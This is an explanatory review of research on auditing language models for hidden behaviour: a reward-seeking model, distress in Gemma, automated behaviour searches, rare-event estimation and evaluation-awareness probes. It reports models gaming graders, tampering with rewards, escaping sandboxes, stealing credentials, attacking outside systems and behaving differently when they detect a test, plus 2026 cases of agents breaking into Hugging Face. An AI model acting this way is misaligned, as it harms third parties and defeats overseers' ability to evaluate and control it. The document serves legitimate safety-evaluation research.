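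The model learned to cheat on these tasks and then behaved much worse in other settings. In simulated security tests it broke out of its restricted environment, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to obtain an answer key. In one simulation it described such a system as real and attacked it anyway. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on biological weapons if that satisfied a grader. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack.

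The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or in which misconduct could not raise the score. Qi and colleagues conclude that it is very hard to tell from normal behavioural evaluations of alignment that anything is wrong. A grader works much like a trigger, but is far more common than a secret phrase. In terms of Srivastava's bound, the share ε of ordinary test conversations that contain a grader may be close to zero, while the share δ of deployment tasks that contain one could be large wherever agents work towards a measurable score.

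Black-box tests still revealed the misconduct when they included a grader and a way to cheat. The model's written reasoning also expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. A tester who asked only ordinary questions would have missed the problem.

To choose better questions, auditors need some idea of what the model might be pursuing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Apollo Research points out that a model that pursues the grader's approval and one that pursues the intended goal behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. As with the red squares and blue circles, the remedy is to make the two rules conflict. Apollo does this by fine-tuning the model on documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If its behaviour then changes to match those beliefs, it was probably seeking reward. Like other tests that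 rely on further training, this one needs controls.

Qi and colleagues found no evidence that the model tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought reward beyond the current task. On this evidence, it had no goal that extended past the episode and so was not a schemer in Carlsmith's sense. But they also show that a model can easily look aligned in tests that do not bring out its motive, so this negative finding deserves some caution.

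They call their conclusion about the cause tentative. The comparison with the earlier version shows that the disposition came from the additional training, but not how much of it came from cheating rather than from intensive reinforcement learning in general. Training a second model for equally long on tasks that do not reward cheating would help separate the two.

They also call for new auditing techniques, such as those based on a model's internals. Their model would be a useful test of these techniques because its training covered many different tasks instead of one narrow subject, and its developers can compare it with the earlier version. Detecting its reward-seeking from activation differences would be better evidence for the method than another success on a model trained on false facts about cakes.

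## Hidden behaviour found in released models

Qi and colleagues created their reward seeker on purpose, but developers usually do not want the odd behaviour that turns up in released models, and may first hear of it from users. In 2025, news outlets reported that Google's Gemini models sometimes reacted to failure with outbursts of self-loathing, and had deleted a user's project. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) tested for this tendency systematically and found a stronger form of it in Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight models.

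### Distress in Gemma

The test gives a model a task and then rejects its answers between two and seven times. Some tasks are number puzzles with no solution, and others are ordinary questions. Claude Sonnet 4 rates each response for frustration from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counts as strong negative emotion. Soligo and colleagues collected 4,000 responses from each of nine models. When a different model rated 260 of the responses again, 78% of its ratings were within one point of the originals.

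In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, Gemma 3 27B reached a rating of 5 or higher more than 70% of the time. Every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families stayed below 1%. One Gemma response reads, "I am clearly failing spectacularly at this problem", and the most extreme ones break down into capital letters and emoticons. Gemma's average rating rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a single-turn test would have shown very little.

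To find the source of the difference, the experimenters compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Base models do not reliably hold conversations, so the experimenters took 20 of Gemma's frustrated responses, cut each one short, and had Claude reword the remaining text to sound less like Gemma. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models then continued these openings, 50 times each.

The three base models behaved fairly similarly. On ordinary questions, where the openings already contained some emotion, 14% of the continuations from OLMo's base model scored 5 or more, compared with 8% for Gemma's and 5% for Qwen's. Later training moved the families in opposite directions. When a puzzle answer began neutrally, 6% of continuations from the instruction-tuned Gemma showed strong distress, compared with 2% from its base model and none from the instruction-tuned Qwen and OLMo.

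The gap between 6% and 2% is about 30 continuations against 10, out of 500. All 500 began from the same ten openings, so one or two unusual openings could account for much of the gap. The openings also came from Gemma, and rewording may not have removed everything that made them easy for Gemma to continue. Still, the pattern across the three families suggests that later training increased Gemma's distress and reduced the others'. The three base models may still have differed in how readily they would learn distress, since Itzhak and colleagues' two base models also looked alike on belief bias until instruction tuning.

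#### Repairing it

DPO on 280 pairs of calm and frustrated puzzle answers reduced the share of Gemma's responses that scored 5 or more from 35% to 0.3%, averaged over all the evaluations. The improvement extended to questions unrelated to puzzles, and scores on mathematics and reasoning did not fall. Fine-tuning on calm answers alone did not work.

On these tests, the repaired model was about as calm as its competitors. But when Soligo and colleagues gave it most of an extremely distressed response to continue, 38% of its continuations scored 5 or more. This share was lower than the unrepaired model's and similar to the base model's. The repair may therefore have removed what later training had added but left the base model's tendency to continue distressed text. None of the models they tested recovered consistently from such an opening.

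Soligo and colleagues also looked for signs that the repair had only hidden the distress. Training the layers from 40 onwards did little, whereas training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training all of them. If the model had merely learned to filter its wording, one might expect changes in the last layers to be enough. A measurement based on the words the middle layers favour also showed less negative emotion after the repair, even while the model was processing highly frustrated text. This is encouraging, though the logit lens, a similar tool, was a poor guide to what affected the answers in *Pando*. Soligo and colleagues say they cannot tell from their behavioural evidence whether the outputs reflect coherent internal states, deliberate role-play or patterns learned from text.

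Developers have reported related signs in their models' safety documents. According to Soligo and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 identified both internal and verbalised distress in specific cases of conflicted reasoning, and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro described the model using a "table flipping emoticon" when frustrated. Only the Anthropic finding draws on the model's internals as well as its behaviour. When a model expresses distress in words, an internal reading can support an interpretation of those words, but it isn't needed to detect the problem. An internal sign of distress would add more if the model's answers were calm.

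### Fabricated code execution in Qwen

In July 2026, the research organisation Transluce published the results of a much wider search than that of Soligo and colleagues, who knew what they were looking for. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open-weight models, with over 175,000 transcripts. The patterns range from inventing a user's name to encouraging self-harm. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered in Russian when asked a question in English about an overcrowded lifeboat. This resembles the language switches that developers planted in the Gaperon models, but nobody is known to have planted this one.

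The search covered behaviours that a single user message can trigger. It used a black-box method that generates and tests prompts in bulk, and a white-box method that evolves prompts towards a chosen behaviour. The white-box method uses the model's internals only to find prompts, and the evidence is the model's response to them. This avoids a problem with probes and sparse autoencoders, which may detect features that have no effect on behaviour.

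One finding was that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fabricates code execution, the behaviour on which Kane and colleagues tested their fine-tuning method. Ordinary testing could easily miss it. Before fine-tuning, 50 test prompts showed almost no sign of it, although 50 clean results cannot rule out a rate of a few per cent.

An automated search of this size needs an accurate judge to decide what counts as a success. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a million attempts will produce about 100 false discoveries, and a search that evolves prompts towards high scores will produce more because it selects prompts that trigger the judge's errors. An early version of Transluce's judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. Chowdhury and colleagues therefore had people label transcripts, and revised each set of criteria until the judge's labels consistently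 matched the human ones.

They then sampled many more responses to the successful prompts to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. Some appear in 1% of responses and others nearly every time. These rates apply to prompts that the search had already selected, so they do not indicate how often users will meet the behaviour. For that, we also need to know how common such prompts are:

frequency in use = how often users send such prompts × how often those prompts produce the behaviour

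A prompt that triggers a behaviour half the time but makes up one in a million messages produces that behaviour once every two million messages. A prompt that triggers it 1% of the time but makes up one in a hundred messages produces it once every 10,000 messages, or 200 times as often.

The failed searches are also hard to turn into rates. Transluce made roughly a million unsuccessful attempts to get angry outbursts from Qwen, and roughly a million to get drug recommendations. If these attempts had been independent random draws from real use, both rates would be below about three or four in a million, with 95% confidence. But an evolving search concentrates on prompts that resemble its earlier ones, so it could miss a quite different trigger. Kane and colleagues report these counts but give no comparable count for fabricated execution, so their figures are not enough to determine how much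 easier that behaviour was to find.

Researchers at Anthropic have tried to keep the search closer to what users do. Their method, abstractive red-teaming, searches over categories of query, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, instead of single prompts. A separate model, trained on natural data, writes many queries for each category, and the researchers test the target model on all of them. If a whole category produces bad answers, a new question of that kind will probably produce one too. Estimating how many users this affects also requires knowing how often users ask questions in that category.

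### Estimating the frequency of extreme responses

The simplest way to estimate how often a behaviour occurs is to run the model on realistic conversations and count. According to Eshra and colleagues, OpenAI's deployment simulation does this, but loses precision when an event is very rare. Their own method, RareTrap (September 2026), approaches extreme responses in stages and tracks how improbable each stage is.

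It needs a score for how extreme a response is. Eshra and colleagues used the length of the response and, separately, its repetitiveness:

r = 1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄

Here D₂ is the share of distinct pairs among all pairs of neighbouring words or word pieces in the response, and D₃ and D₄ are the same for runs of three and four. The score is 0 for a response that never repeats a pair, and 1 − ⅛, or 0.875, for one in which only half of the runs of each length are distinct.

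The method also needs a precise definition of a random prompt. Eshra and colleagues draw a short list z of numbers from a normal distribution and use it to calculate a point for each position ℓ in the prompt:

e_ℓ = μ + C^½ · Q · R_ℓ · z

μ and C come from a second language model, called the surrogate. μ is the average of the surrogate's token vectors, and C describes how those vectors spread out. Q and R_ℓ are fixed random matrices. The prompt's token at each position is the one whose vector is nearest to e_ℓ. The target model always responds with the most probable next token, so each z produces exactly one response and one score.

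The sampling then proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a set of random prompts and score the responses.
2. Keep the most extreme tenth, say, and note the lowest score among them.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind the surviving prompts, accepting only changes that keep the response at or above that score, until the set is full again.
4. Repeat with the new set until enough responses pass the target score.

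The probability of passing the target is a product of much larger probabilities:

P(target) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(target, given the last level)

Suppose each set contains 100 prompts and, after three rounds of keeping the top tenth, 20 of the 100 current responses pass the target. The estimate is 0.1³ × 0.2 = 0.0002, or one prompt in 5,000. Reaching this estimate takes about 370 responses. The same number of random prompts would most likely produce no response that passes the target.

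Eshra and colleagues report that as few as 200 evaluations can be enough. They induced very long responses in ten open-weight models and two commercial ones, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested repetition only in the open-weight models.

This method might suit distress, because responses range from a brief apology to a breakdown. It suits fabricated code execution less well, because there may be no response that almost claims to have run code. The small changes could also miss an extreme region if its prompts are unlike those that cause mildly extreme responses, and the estimate would then be too low.

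#### Why the choice of prompts matters

The estimate depends on both the model and the prompt distribution. Suppose a model rambles only when a prompt contains a long run of programming symbols. If one surrogate produces such a prompt once in 50 draws and another once in 5,000, the two estimates for the same model will differ by a factor of 100. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially with the surrogate.

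RareTrap picks the token at each position without regard to grammar, so few of its prompts are likely to resemble anything a user would type. Eshra and colleagues describe the resulting probabilities as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how common a behaviour is in deployment. A developer can still use these probabilities to compare two models on the same basis. Applying the staged method to realistic conversations would be more useful but harder, because it requires small random changes that preserve the overall distribution. Such changes are easy to make to normally distributed numbers, but nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of real conversations.

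### Whether models can tell that they are being tested

Even a perfectly realistic estimate could mislead if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) compares what probes can detect of this recognition with the models' answers when asked about it. The study covers 11 models from three families, with 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights.

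Manek built the probe from 203 pairs of prompts, each with an answer that marked it as either a test or real use, by taking the difference between the average activations for the two. Manek then used the probe to rank 400 descriptions from an existing benchmark, half of tests and half of real deployments, and also asked each model directly to classify the same descriptions.

Manek reports an AUROC for the probe and an accuracy for the answers, and these are on different scales. If the probe's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for the two kinds of item, the best accuracy that a single cut-off can achieve is

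accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The third column below applies this conversion to Manek's figures:

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Equivalent accuracy (%) | Accuracy of the model's answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.711 | 65 | 56.0 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B | 0.791 | 72 | 49.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.792 | 72 | 47.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 0.690 | 64 | 59.0 |
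| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 0.754 | 69 | 61.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 0.730 | 67 | 58.8 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 0.756 | 69 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 0.660 | 61 | 61.0 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 0.586 | 56 | 50.7 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.873 | 79 | 50.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.694 | 64 | 51.5 |

In nine of the 11 models, the probe separated tests from deployments better than the model's own answers did. For the smallest Gemma, the model's answers did better than the probe, and for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma, the two did equally well. The figures for the smallest Llama exclude the 40% of its answers that did not give a usable label.

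Neither measure rises steadily with size. In Gemma both fall, and in Qwen the probe does best on the models with 1.5 and 3 billion weights, whose answers are no better than chance. Manek presents this as evidence against an earlier claim that awareness of evaluation grows with size according to a simple law. Manek also looked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmark and found none.

The probe scores are probably somewhat too high, because Manek chose the best layer for each model using the same items on which the result is reported. In the larger Qwen models, the best layer was very near the start of the network. Qwen 14B has 48 layers, so the reported relative depth of 0.021 is the first layer, and Manek records activations before the layer processes them. At that point the network has not combined any words, so the probe can only be responding to which words occur in the item,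 much as a word count would. This explanation seems more likely than Manek's suggestion that the larger Qwen models may represent the test setting more abstractly and earlier. An untrained network or a plain word-count classifier would be a good control.

Asking a model to classify a situation also does not show whether it acts differently in tests. A better experiment would give the model the same opportunity to misbehave in settings that look like tests and settings that look real, then remove the direction the probe found to see whether any difference in behaviour disappears. All three model families date from 2024, and the largest model is small by current standards, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading systems.

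### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI had planned to release a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters relayed in September. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Behavioural testing found this serious problem before the public had access to the model. However, one success is not enough to estimate how many problems such tests miss, because a missed problem stays unknown until something goes wrong.

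In July, during an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked. Earlier testing had not prevented this. The evaluation did in a sense reveal the agents' disposition to behave this way, but only once they had acted on it against a real company.

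The agents' apparent interest in the scoring resembles the behaviour of Anthropic's reward seeker, but the published facts do not establish that reinforcement learning caused both. The agents could also have drawn on accounts of hacking in their pretraining text, or the behaviour may have depended on their ability to exchange messages, which is a feature of how they were run and not of their weights. Neither case provides evidence that the architecture was responsible.

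### What it would take to establish an origin

A developer could begin by running the same tests on saved checkpoints from each stage of training. This would show when the behaviour first appears, but not necessarily when the disposition arose, because an earlier stage may have made the model ready to learn it. To identify a cause, the developer has to change one stage and repeat everything that follows:

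| Suspected origin | Comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Particular fine-tuning data | The same base model, fine-tuned again without those data |
| Rewards for cheating | Equally long reinforcement learning on tasks that do not reward cheating |
| Pretraining text | The same architecture and starting weights, pretrained on different text, with the same later training |
| Architecture | Different architectures, with the same data at every stage |

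Each comparison needs several random seeds, since D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model trained on identical data can fail differently. Pretraining a leading model several times would be extremely expensive, so for the largest models the last two comparisons may be practical only on smaller versions, which might not show the behaviour.

Part of this work can already be done for Gemma. Soligo and colleagues had no access to Google's later training data or intermediate checkpoints, and could not isolate what increased the distress. But Gemma's base model and OLMo's instruction data are both available, so someone could fine-tune the Gemma and OLMo base models on that data and run the distress test on both. If both were calm, Google's later training would be the likely cause of Gemma's distress. If only Gemma showed distress, the cause would lie at least partly in its base model,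 even though that model showed similar distress to the other base models before fine-tuning.
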